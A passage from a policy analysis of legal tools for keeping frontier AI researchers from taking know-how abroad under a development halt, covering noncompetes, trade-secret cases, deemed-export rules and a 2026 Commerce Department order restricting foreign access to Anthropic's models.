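China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who owe their employer a duty of confidentiality. They can last up to two years, and the employer must pay compensation every month. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, the default set by the Supreme People's Court is 30 percent of the employee's former average wage. An employee whose company fails to pay for three months can ask to be released from the noncompete. The Hangzhou researcher could therefore receive less than a third of their old pay and have to wait longer than any of the other three.

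### Long paid waits at Google DeepMind

The best-known use of these contracts at a frontier lab is at Google DeepMind in London. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* draws on former employees and other press reports, chiefly Business Insider's in 2025. It describes noncompetes that kept DeepMind staff, especially those working on the Gemini models, from joining rivals such as OpenAI or Microsoft for months. It says some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave. One former employee doubted that anyone would want to hire a person who couldn't start for a year, a wait the employee called "forever in AI".

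The complaints became public when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, posted about them on X. His advice was "don't sign these contracts", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. These accounts all come from people who disliked the practice, and they do not establish how many employees have such clauses or how often DeepMind has gone to court over one. DeepMind probably seldom needs to, since a researcher on full pay has little reason to risk a lawsuit to start a new job a few months earlier.

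People still leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) lists several, including David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaGo. He left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up now valued at $5.1 billion. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, another start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave.

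The founders' complaint is also the best evidence that the clauses have an effect. Because know-how ages, a year's delay can make a researcher's knowledge much less useful to a fast-moving rival. The British government wants to end such delays so that ideas spread between companies, whereas governments that had agreed to halt frontier development would want to limit that spread. The British working paper cites an FTC estimate that an American ban on noncompetes would raise the number of patents by 20 to 34 percent a year, partly by letting people take what they know to new firms.

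### Whether a clause outlives the business it protects

A government would have legal difficulty enforcing a halt with these contracts, because the noncompete seems to lapse just when the government first needs it. Suppose the London lab has to stop frontier development, and the Briton resigns to do the same work for a lab in a non-member state. The old lab can enforce the noncompete only if it has a legitimate business interest to protect. But it no longer has a frontier business, and the law forbids it to restart one, so the new employer can't take any frontier work away from it.

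California's code makes this logic explicit in one of the exceptions to its ban on noncompetes. Under section 16601, someone who sells a business may promise the buyer not to compete, but only for as long as the buyer carries on a similar business. Chinese law has much the same effect because it defines a noncompete as covering only employers that compete with the old one.

English courts judge whether a noncompete clause is reasonable as of the day the parties signed it, according to the legal blog MediaWrites. A clause that was reasonable when the lab was competing with its rivals therefore does not become void because the lab later stops competing. But an injunction is at the judge's discretion, and a judge may well ask what harm the lab would suffer today. The wording could also defeat the clause. Ms Tillman's barred her only from businesses "in competition with" those she had worked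 on in her last year, and arguably nobody competes with a business that has shut. English courts do not appear to have decided a case about an employer that the state had ordered out of its own field.

An excluded firm would also keep some interests worth protecting. It would probably go on selling access to its existing models, and a foreign lab with a better model could take those customers. Its unpublished methods might be worth money to the joint project. These interests are probably the best answer to the lapse argument, and they might keep many clauses enforceable for a year or so after a ban.

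Even so, the firm would have to want to enforce noncompetes and garden leave. A company that has lost its frontier business has little commercial reason to pay frontier researchers to stay at home, or to pay lawyers to pursue those who go to work elsewhere. It would be more likely to dismiss them. If it did so without proper notice, English law would generally free them from their noncompetes, under a rule the House of Lords laid down in 1909.

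The joint project could get round this by taking over the contracts, since, unlike the excluded firm, it would be doing frontier development and would have secrets to protect. If it bought a lab's frontier division as a going concern, the staff would normally transfer under English law with their contracts intact. But employees can object to such a transfer, and those who most wanted to work elsewhere presumably would. The transferred clauses would still run out after six or twelve months, while the agreement might last for decades. In California, the project could take over only promises from people who sold their own stake in the company, which might bind a founder but not an ordinary engineer.

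Another option is for the state to pay for the restrictions. Public money would remove the excluded firm's reason to let people go, and it would bring unpaid noncompetes into line with the rule in France, Germany and Italy, where the employer must compensate a worker for the whole period. But it would not give the firm a business interest for the noncompete to protect, which an English court would still require. Garden leave avoids part of that problem, because people who are still employed owe their employer loyalty anyway. But the government could not lengthen anyone's notice period without their consent, so a researcher with a good offer from abroad could decline the new contract and serve out the old one.

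The remaining option is a statute that bars former frontier researchers from doing frontier development for anyone else. The statute would not have to protect an employer's business interest, because that requirement comes from the restraint-of-trade doctrine, which governs contracts and which a legislature can override. A federal statute could also override California's ban on noncompetes. The FTC lacked the power to ban noncompetes by rule, which suggests that a regulator could not impose this restriction without legislation.

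It would be odd to call the result a noncompete, though.

The state would enforce a legal restriction on frontier AI researchers through fines or prison, and the restriction could apply to people who had never signed an agreement. It would amount to a ban on practising an occupation, and courts would review it as one.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Evidence on how noncompetes affect technical workers comes largely from an accidental repeal in Michigan. The state had banned the clauses since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed several older statutes, including the one containing the ban. More than twenty pages of official analysis of the bill do not list noncompetes as a reason for it, and a lawyer who practised there at the time recalled that the change came "out of the blue". Clauses that employees had signed while the ban was in force became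 enforceable. Two years later the legislature added a reasonableness test, backdated to 1985, but did not restore the ban.

The accident was useful to researchers because neither companies nor workers had caused it. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents, which name both inventors and their employers, to track when inventors changed jobs. It compared the change in Michigan after 1985 with the change over the same years in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, adjusting for the car industry's weight in Michigan's economy. Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers. The effect was strongest for those with firm-specific skills and those who worked in a narrow technical field, a description that fits many frontier AI researchers.

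That study covered moves between employers. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, examined whether inventors also left the state. They used patents granted between 1975 and 2005 to reconstruct the careers of 540,780 inventors, and compared Michigan with ten states that restricted noncompetes throughout, including California and Washington. After the change, Michigan's emigration rate rose to 1.35 times its earlier level, while the rate in the comparison states fell to 0.68 times its earlier level. Emigration from Michigan therefore roughly doubled relative to the comparison states.

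The emigrants went to states where noncompetes were unenforceable, and the effect was greatest among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents were more influential. The result did not depend on any one industry, and it did not show up in placebo tests. One engineer told Marx, Singh and Fleming that a noncompete was "the only reason I'm working in California today." The engineer had worked for a search company in New York and had an offer from a competitor nearby, but when the old employer threatened to sue, the new one moved the job to its California office.

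The two studies weaken the case for using noncompetes against talent flight. The moves that became rarer were mostly between employers in the same state, and these would do little harm under an international ban because local rivals would have stopped frontier development too. Moves to places where the clause was unenforceable became more common, and under an agreement those places would be the countries outside it. A noncompete that applied only locally could therefore help cause the emigration it was meant to prevent, and would tend to push out the people a government least wanted to lose.

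It would be a mistake to apply the factor of two to AI. Moving abroad is a much bigger step than moving from Detroit to San Francisco, which requires no visa, new language or change of passport. Michigan's inventors were also free to do the same work after they moved, whereas a do-not-assist rule that followed citizens abroad would make a move to a non-member state a crime. The Michigan evidence supports bringing more states into the agreement, to leave fewer havens, before tightening contracts at home.

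A broad statute could force Chinese visa holders to leave the United States too. A foreign worker who loses a job there generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, which would be much harder if the statute also barred related AI work.

### Employers beyond the court's reach

A former employer has little legal power over a lab in a non-member state. An English judge can order a British researcher not to start work there, but the order is a real threat only while the researcher, or their house and savings, are in England. Once the researcher and those assets are abroad, the old lab would have to persuade a local court to help. Courts in many countries will collect a debt that a foreign court has awarded but will not enforce a foreign injunction. The new employer never signed the contract. The old lab could try to sue it for inducing the breach, but a judgment is of little use against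 a company with no property in England.

Courts can also refuse on principle to enforce a noncompete clause from another jurisdiction. Marx, Singh and Fleming describe a 1998 case in which an employee of a Maryland firm took a job in California, and the California court declined to enforce the Maryland clause because it conflicted with California law. A government outside the agreement that was trying to recruit frontier researchers would have even less reason to cooperate than one U.S. state has with another.

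An employer can withhold compensation it has not yet paid, such as shares that an employee earns by staying, without going to a foreign court. The Department for Business and Trade expects some companies to turn to this if Britain bans noncompetes. It might work well on a researcher with millions in unvested stock, but a ban on frontier development could reduce the value of an excluded firm's shares just when the firm needed them as a deterrent.

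Noncompetes would also be hard to enforce against researchers who join covert projects. Companies like these clauses partly because it is usually easy to find out whether a former employee has joined a competitor, but hard to prove that they have passed on a secret. A covert project would not announce its hires, so a company would have to discover the breach before it could enforce the clause.

### What a barred researcher loses

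The legal objection to these restraints goes back at least to 1414, when the judge in the earliest recorded English case threatened to jail a plaintiff for trying to stop a cloth dyer from working in the same town for six months. The UK Supreme Court still traces the modern doctrine to the importance of the freedom to work. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which Britain and China have ratified and the United States has signed but not ratified, recognises a right to earn a living by work that a person freely chooses or accepts. States may limit that right by law, but only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

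Noncompete clauses can also lead workers to leave their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016), a separate study of the Michigan change, found that technical professionals there became more likely to switch industries than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less. A researcher's move into medical software would suit a government trying to contain know-how, but the researcher would still lose years of specialised skill and some income.

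Noncompetes also weaken the bargaining power of employees who stay, since people get raises largely because they could leave. The British working paper cites a 2021 study in which stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings by as much as 4 percent. Few workers negotiate the clause, and a 2009 survey of engineers found that about 70 percent of the time, the company asked for it only after they had accepted the job. Under an agreement, the imbalance would be far greater because the joint project would be the only lawful employer for frontier work.

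Continued pay, the usual reply to this objection, replaces lost income and would make a short restraint much easier to defend. But DeepMind's researchers were unhappy about waiting even though they kept their pay, because they feared losing their place in a fast-moving field. The longer the wait, the less a salary makes up for that loss. A researcher can probably catch up after a year at home, but may have no research career to go back to after ten.

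The broader the restraint, the more of this loss it causes. The agreement would already outlaw frontier development in member states, so a clause limited to that work would take away little more than the freedom to do it in a non-member state. A clause like those at DeepMind, which keep people from joining a rival lab at all, could also stop a former frontier researcher from doing AI work that the agreement still allows.

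## Trade secrets and the skills an employee may keep

Trade-secret law restricts researchers less than a noncompete does. They may take any job, even at a direct rival, as long as they don't use or pass on the old firm's secrets. Trade-secret law also applies in California, and it binds those who never signed a contract, including the new employer.

The main American civil statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court. Under the U.S. Code, almost any technical or business information, "whether tangible or intangible", can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. To win, the company must show misappropriation, which means that someone acquired the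 secret improperly, or used or disclosed it without consent when they knew or should have known that they had no right to. It is legal to work out the same information independently.

xAI claimed in a *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer that trade secrets protect nearly everything it develops, from model weights to "know-how". That is plausible for weights but too broad for know-how, because employees keep their skills. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, covers both halves of the rule. Facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the usual conditions, but personal skills and talents are not. Otherwise engineers would become less employable with every year of experience.

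A company cannot easily use a contract to change which skills and knowledge an employee may keep. Under xAI's employment agreement, any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage is confidential. But in 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement so broad that it effectively barred a trading firm's former employee from working in his field.

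### Inevitable disclosure

A company often cannot prove that a former employee has used a secret until the damage is done. Some American courts therefore accept an argument, called inevitable disclosure, that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee could not do it without using the old firm's secrets. A judge who agrees can block the job even if the employee has taken no files and promises to disclose nothing. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that barred a PepsiCo manager for about five months from a similar job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year and had misled the company about his job plans.

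This doctrine would be very useful to a government worried about talent flight, because its factual premise is nearly always true in AI research. Someone who has watched an expensive training run fail cannot plan the next one as if they hadn't. But the doctrine would restrict almost everyone with frontier experience for the same reason, whether or not they are honest, and the most experienced people would find it hardest to change jobs.

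California's courts rejected the doctrine in 2002, in a case about a lockmaker's sales executive who had moved to a competitor. The court objected that the doctrine would give the employer an after-the-fact noncompete that the employee had never agreed to and that state law would have voided anyway. Congress took a similar view in the DTSA. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge can forbid threatened misappropriation but cannot prevent someone from taking a job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not "merely on the information the person knows". The order also cannot conflict with state laws that protect the right to practise a lawful profession.

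The American in San Francisco could therefore start at a rival the day after leaving, provided she took no files. Illinois and some other states still accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine, but few frontier researchers work there.

### Levandowski, Ding and Li

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, and a month later he left to found a self-driving truck company that Uber soon bought. Waymo sued Uber in 2017. Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, a laser sensor. But he refused to protect some of what Waymo claimed, because general engineering principles are part of the "intellectual equipment" of technical employees. The companies settled a few days into the trial, and Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about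 $245 million.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count, over a file that tracked the project's progress, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it.

Linwei Ding's case is closer to frontier AI. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he spent about a year from spring 2022 copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, which described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands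 of chips work as one machine. Meanwhile, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, telling investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, a Beijing start-up investor, two of that investor's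 funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who helped train its Grok models and had access to all its technology. The company alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later. xAI says he deleted his browser history and renamed files to hide the copying, then admitted to it in a handwritten document with his lawyer present.

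Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and passwords. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. This was a heavy restriction on someone who had not yet had a trial, and it let his former employer decide when he could go back to work, although the order was due to expire on 7 October unless extended. Li's lawyer worried that complying might incriminate him, because he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

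The order makes sense only because Li allegedly had files. An investigator can search a laptop and confirm that a file is gone, but can't confirm that a person has forgotten xAI's methods, so the same order against someone who only remembered them would have had no obvious point at which to end.

xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, and Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again, and in June she dismissed the case for good. Asking a new hire to talk about past work, she held, is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

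Employers sometimes win cases over information that an employee only remembered. In 2008 Ohio's supreme court ruled against a man who had taken nothing from a pension firm except client names he remembered. But his use of the names was easy to prove, because he had contacted the clients. A lab that trains a model with settings an employee remembers from a rival does so on its own computers, and the source of the settings probably could not be identified from the finished model.

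### Settings, failures and hunches

Suppose the American remembers the learning-rate schedule from the old lab's last big training run. The learning rate controls how much a model's weights change at each training step, and the schedule, which might be only half a dozen numbers, sets how that rate rises and falls over the run. The usual shape, a short rise and a long decline, appears in hundreds of papers, so nobody can own it. The lab's exact numbers could be a trade secret if they are unpublished and would save a rival expensive testing, even though the researcher carries them only in memory. But they might not suit a different model, which would reduce their value and weaken the claim.

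The knowledge that a promising method failed after a month of computing can also be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and costly research which proves that a process will not work. But it is hard to see how a researcher could obey an order not to use such knowledge. The researcher would have to keep quiet while new colleagues spent a month finding out the same thing, and a judge would have trouble telling whether the researcher was obeying the order or had no ideas to offer.

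A researcher can almost certainly keep a sense of which experiments to try first. A company's lawyer might argue that this sense is only the accumulated memory of failed experiments, each of them secret. The argument has some force, because people largely do acquire the sense that way. But California requires a company to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side, and the company is unlikely to be able to identify which failures produced a hunch if the researcher cannot.

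Trade-secret law gives the least protection to the frontier know-how that is hardest to replace. It protects code and exact settings, which AI agents can increasingly write or find for themselves, but leaves researchers free to sell the judgment that those agents still lack.

### Secrets their owner may not use

An agreement that halted frontier development would leave excluded firms with valuable methods that they could not lawfully use. The methods would probably still be trade secrets, because potential value counts as well as actual value. A firm might license them to the joint project, and a lab in a non-member state would pay for them. But the firm would have to keep taking reasonable measures to protect the methods, and it could lose trade secret protection if it dismissed its security staff along with its researchers.

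Criminal law may not protect secrets that a firm can no longer use commercially. The ordinary theft offence, section 1832, covers only secrets related to a product or service used, or intended for use, in commerce. The thief must also intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied Goldman Sachs's trading code, partly because the bank used the code internally and had no plans to sell it. Congress widened the law that December to cover such cases. But even the wider law might not protect a half-finished frontier model that its owner is barred from completing or selling, and a defence lawyer would ask how its theft injured the owner. Methods that also support the firm's existing products would be better protected.

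Trade-secret law protects companies from losing their secrets against their will, so it does not stop an excluded firm from selling its methods to a foreign lab or letting former staff take them along. A government would need another law to prevent that. If the joint project bought the secrets, it could sue over their misuse itself, and a government could go further and classify them.

Even a firm that did sue might get only a short injunction. *Getting the Remedy Just Right* (Cundiff, 2017) explains that under the uniform act, an injunction ends once the secret no longer exists, although a judge may extend it for a reasonable period. Courts often base the length on how long a competitor would need to catch up lawfully. During a halt, competitors might take many years to catch up, which would support a long injunction, but the judge would be protecting the owner's lead in work that the owner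 was also barred from doing.

Trade secret law could also make the agreement harder to enforce. The DTSA protects people who report a suspected crime by disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer. It does not mention international inspectors, so a researcher who took evidence of a covert project to the agreement's technical body might need a new exemption.

### When a foreign government benefits

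Section 1831, which punishes economic espionage with up to 15 years in prison, fills part of the gap. It does not require a commercial product or an injury to the owner, so it would protect an excluded firm's unfinished model. Prosecutors must instead prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls. Chhabria had ruled earlier in Ding's case that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and that the thief need not have handed anything over, Courthouse News reported.

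The charge still failed, largely because of timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023. It suggested only that by then he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in Chhabria's words, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Researchers may well copy files first and look for a buyer later, so the same problem could recur.

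The charge can succeed when the link to a foreign government is clearer. A jury convicted a General Electric engineer of conspiracy to commit economic espionage after he sent turbine files to a partner in China while seeking money from Chinese government bodies (Midpage, *United States v. Zheng*, 2024). The charge would presumably be even easier to prove if a state laboratory openly recruited frontier researchers and sought their files. A private lab abroad would fall outside section 1831 unless a foreign government controlled it or the researcher knew that one would benefit, and so would a covert project run by an American company.

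Prosecutors may also be unable to reach the buyer. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped its prosecution of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of obtaining DuPont's secret process for making white pigment, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Walter Liew, the California consultant who sold Pangang the process, had received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

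Both American offences cover acts abroad if the offender is a US national or if part of the crime happened in the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They would therefore apply to the American anywhere, and to the Chinese visa holder for copying files in San Francisco. The Briton and the Hangzhou researcher would mostly be subject to their own countries' laws. Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, taking trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. China's version, added to its criminal code in 2021, is broader because the recipient can be any foreign organisation or person, including a private company.

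All of these offences require a trade secret, so a researcher can do good work for a foreign state's laboratory without committing any of them, provided they take no files and reveal none of the old firm's confidential information.

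## Deemed exports: sharing technology with foreign nationals at home

Trade-secret law lets a company share its own secrets, but export law requires it to get permission before passing a technology on a government's control list to certain foreigners. In the United States, it may need permission even if the technology never leaves the country. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague there, the law treats the conversation as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export.

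The deemed-export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly cover civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these regulations. Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have had to follow the rule for decades. It became urgent for AI labs in June 2026, when the department used export law to block one lab's foreign employees from accessing their own company's best models.

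### From a conversation to an export

Suppose the American in San Francisco explains an unpublished training method to the Chinese visa holder at the next desk. Under section 734.13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, she has made an export if she released "technology" or source code to a foreign person. Technology is information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, whether or not it is written down. Source code is a program as programmers write it. The rule does not cover object code, the version that a machine runs. A method for training a model seems to fit the definition of technology. A researcher's general judgment fits much less well, because it is hard to describe a hunch as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

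A researcher releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague if she describes it in speech or writing, or lets the colleague inspect something that reveals it. Showing the colleague a whiteboard of equations could count, but walking the colleague past a row of servers would not, unless the colleague could learn the technology by looking at them. Giving someone a password that she knows will open controlled files requires the same permission as handing over the files.

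Even then, she may not need a license. BIS requires one only where the Commerce Control List, or another part of the regulations, restricts that technology for that destination, person or use. The destination here is China, even though the conversation took place in California, because BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. In unclear cases, officials look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. ITAR, the separate set of rules for weapons technology, is stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under ITAR counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the person has ever held.

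The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, naturalised citizens, refugees or people with asylum, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The regulations do not count any of these people as foreign. For refugees and people with asylum, BIS borrows its category from an immigration statute that forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship. Permanent residents are presumably exempt because they have settled in the country and the government has already checked them. If the visa holder received a green card on Tuesday, the American could explain the method on Wednesday without a license, even though neither person's trustworthiness had changed.

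A company applies for a separate license for each employee. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the application includes the employee's résumé, which officials read for signs that the technology might end up somewhere else. The employee cannot do the controlled work until BIS decides. BIS can attach conditions to the license, such as a technology control plan, a company's written procedure for who may see what. Some exceptions let companies share technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The licensing question can come up before the job starts because, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* notes, an employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether it will need an export license for the worker.

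The rule also applies to American technology abroad. If the London lab shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee there, BIS generally treats this as a re-export to China.

### What anyone may share

The regulations do not cover unclassified technology that anyone can find in a library, hear about at an open conference or read about on a public website, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make gun parts. They also do not cover a manuscript that an author sends to a journal in the hope of publication. The American could discuss any published paper with the visa holder in as much detail as the paper contains.

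Under these regulations, a company that may not explain a method to one Chinese employee may still post it on the internet for everybody. Commercial interest normally keeps companies from publishing their methods, but an excluded firm with no further use for its training methods might be willing to do so. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the related point that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. MIRI's draft agreement would close this gap by forbidding publication, which would raise free-speech problems in the United States.

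The regulations also exempt ordinary university courses and fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. Most academic scientists can therefore ignore their students' nationality, but a frontier lab has to consider its employees' nationality because a result loses the exemption as soon as the lab decides to keep it proprietary.

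A halt on frontier development would probably shrink the research exemption. The exemption covers only research whose results scientists are free to share, so work that a government forbade them to publish would fall within the regulations. If BIS also added that work to the control list, university departments that had never checked anyone's nationality would have to start doing so.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

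The control list did have an entry for frontier models for a while. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry, 4E091, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a hundred times the limit the MAGIC proposal suggested for everyone outside its own project. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company would have needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control did not cover smaller models or any model with open weights.

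Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so companies had to judge how much risk they ran by ignoring the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's chief auditor to examine the announcement's legal status. The control had still not been formally repealed when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) appeared.

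The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds most of the 2025 rule and acknowledges that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that 4E091 is among the rescinded parts. The new rule covers chips, restricting overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and requiring licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

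Even if BIS had kept the weights control, it would have done little to prevent talent flight, because it covered the product of training and not the methods that researchers remember. To restrict what researchers tell each other, BIS would need a new entry for training methods. Its officials would have to describe unpublished techniques precisely enough for an engineer to recognise them, without disclosing how they work, and update the description as the field changed.

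### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered its own foreign employees.

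The company could not verify each user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular activity. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly often for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging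 technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation also lets the department require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick's use of both powers was open to challenge. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. A model counts as "technology" only if it is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that customers who use software over the internet, without receiving its code, have not received an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to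 Fable an Export?* treats the question as unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The government and the company gave different accounts of what had gone wrong. Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to The State of AI's digest of press reports, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

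Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. It also said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* adds that in one case the model also showed how someone could abuse a flaw, which makes the trick look somewhat more serious.

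Outside opinion was also divided. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* set out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish".

The department withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the order altogether. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the restrictions if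 the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

The order to Anthropic revived fears at other labs that their foreign employees would also be barred from frontier models. Administration officials had earlier suggested such a ban for all American labs, and dropped the idea from a June executive order only after the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff over the weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, The State of AI reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

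The episode is a limited test of restrictions on people because Lutnick targeted a product. It does show that the department can act within hours and without a hearing, by sending a letter to one company. But Anthropic's foreign engineers lost only the use of the models. They still knew how they had built the models, and the order would not have stopped any of them from resigning and taking that knowledge to another country.

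### What the rule cannot hold back

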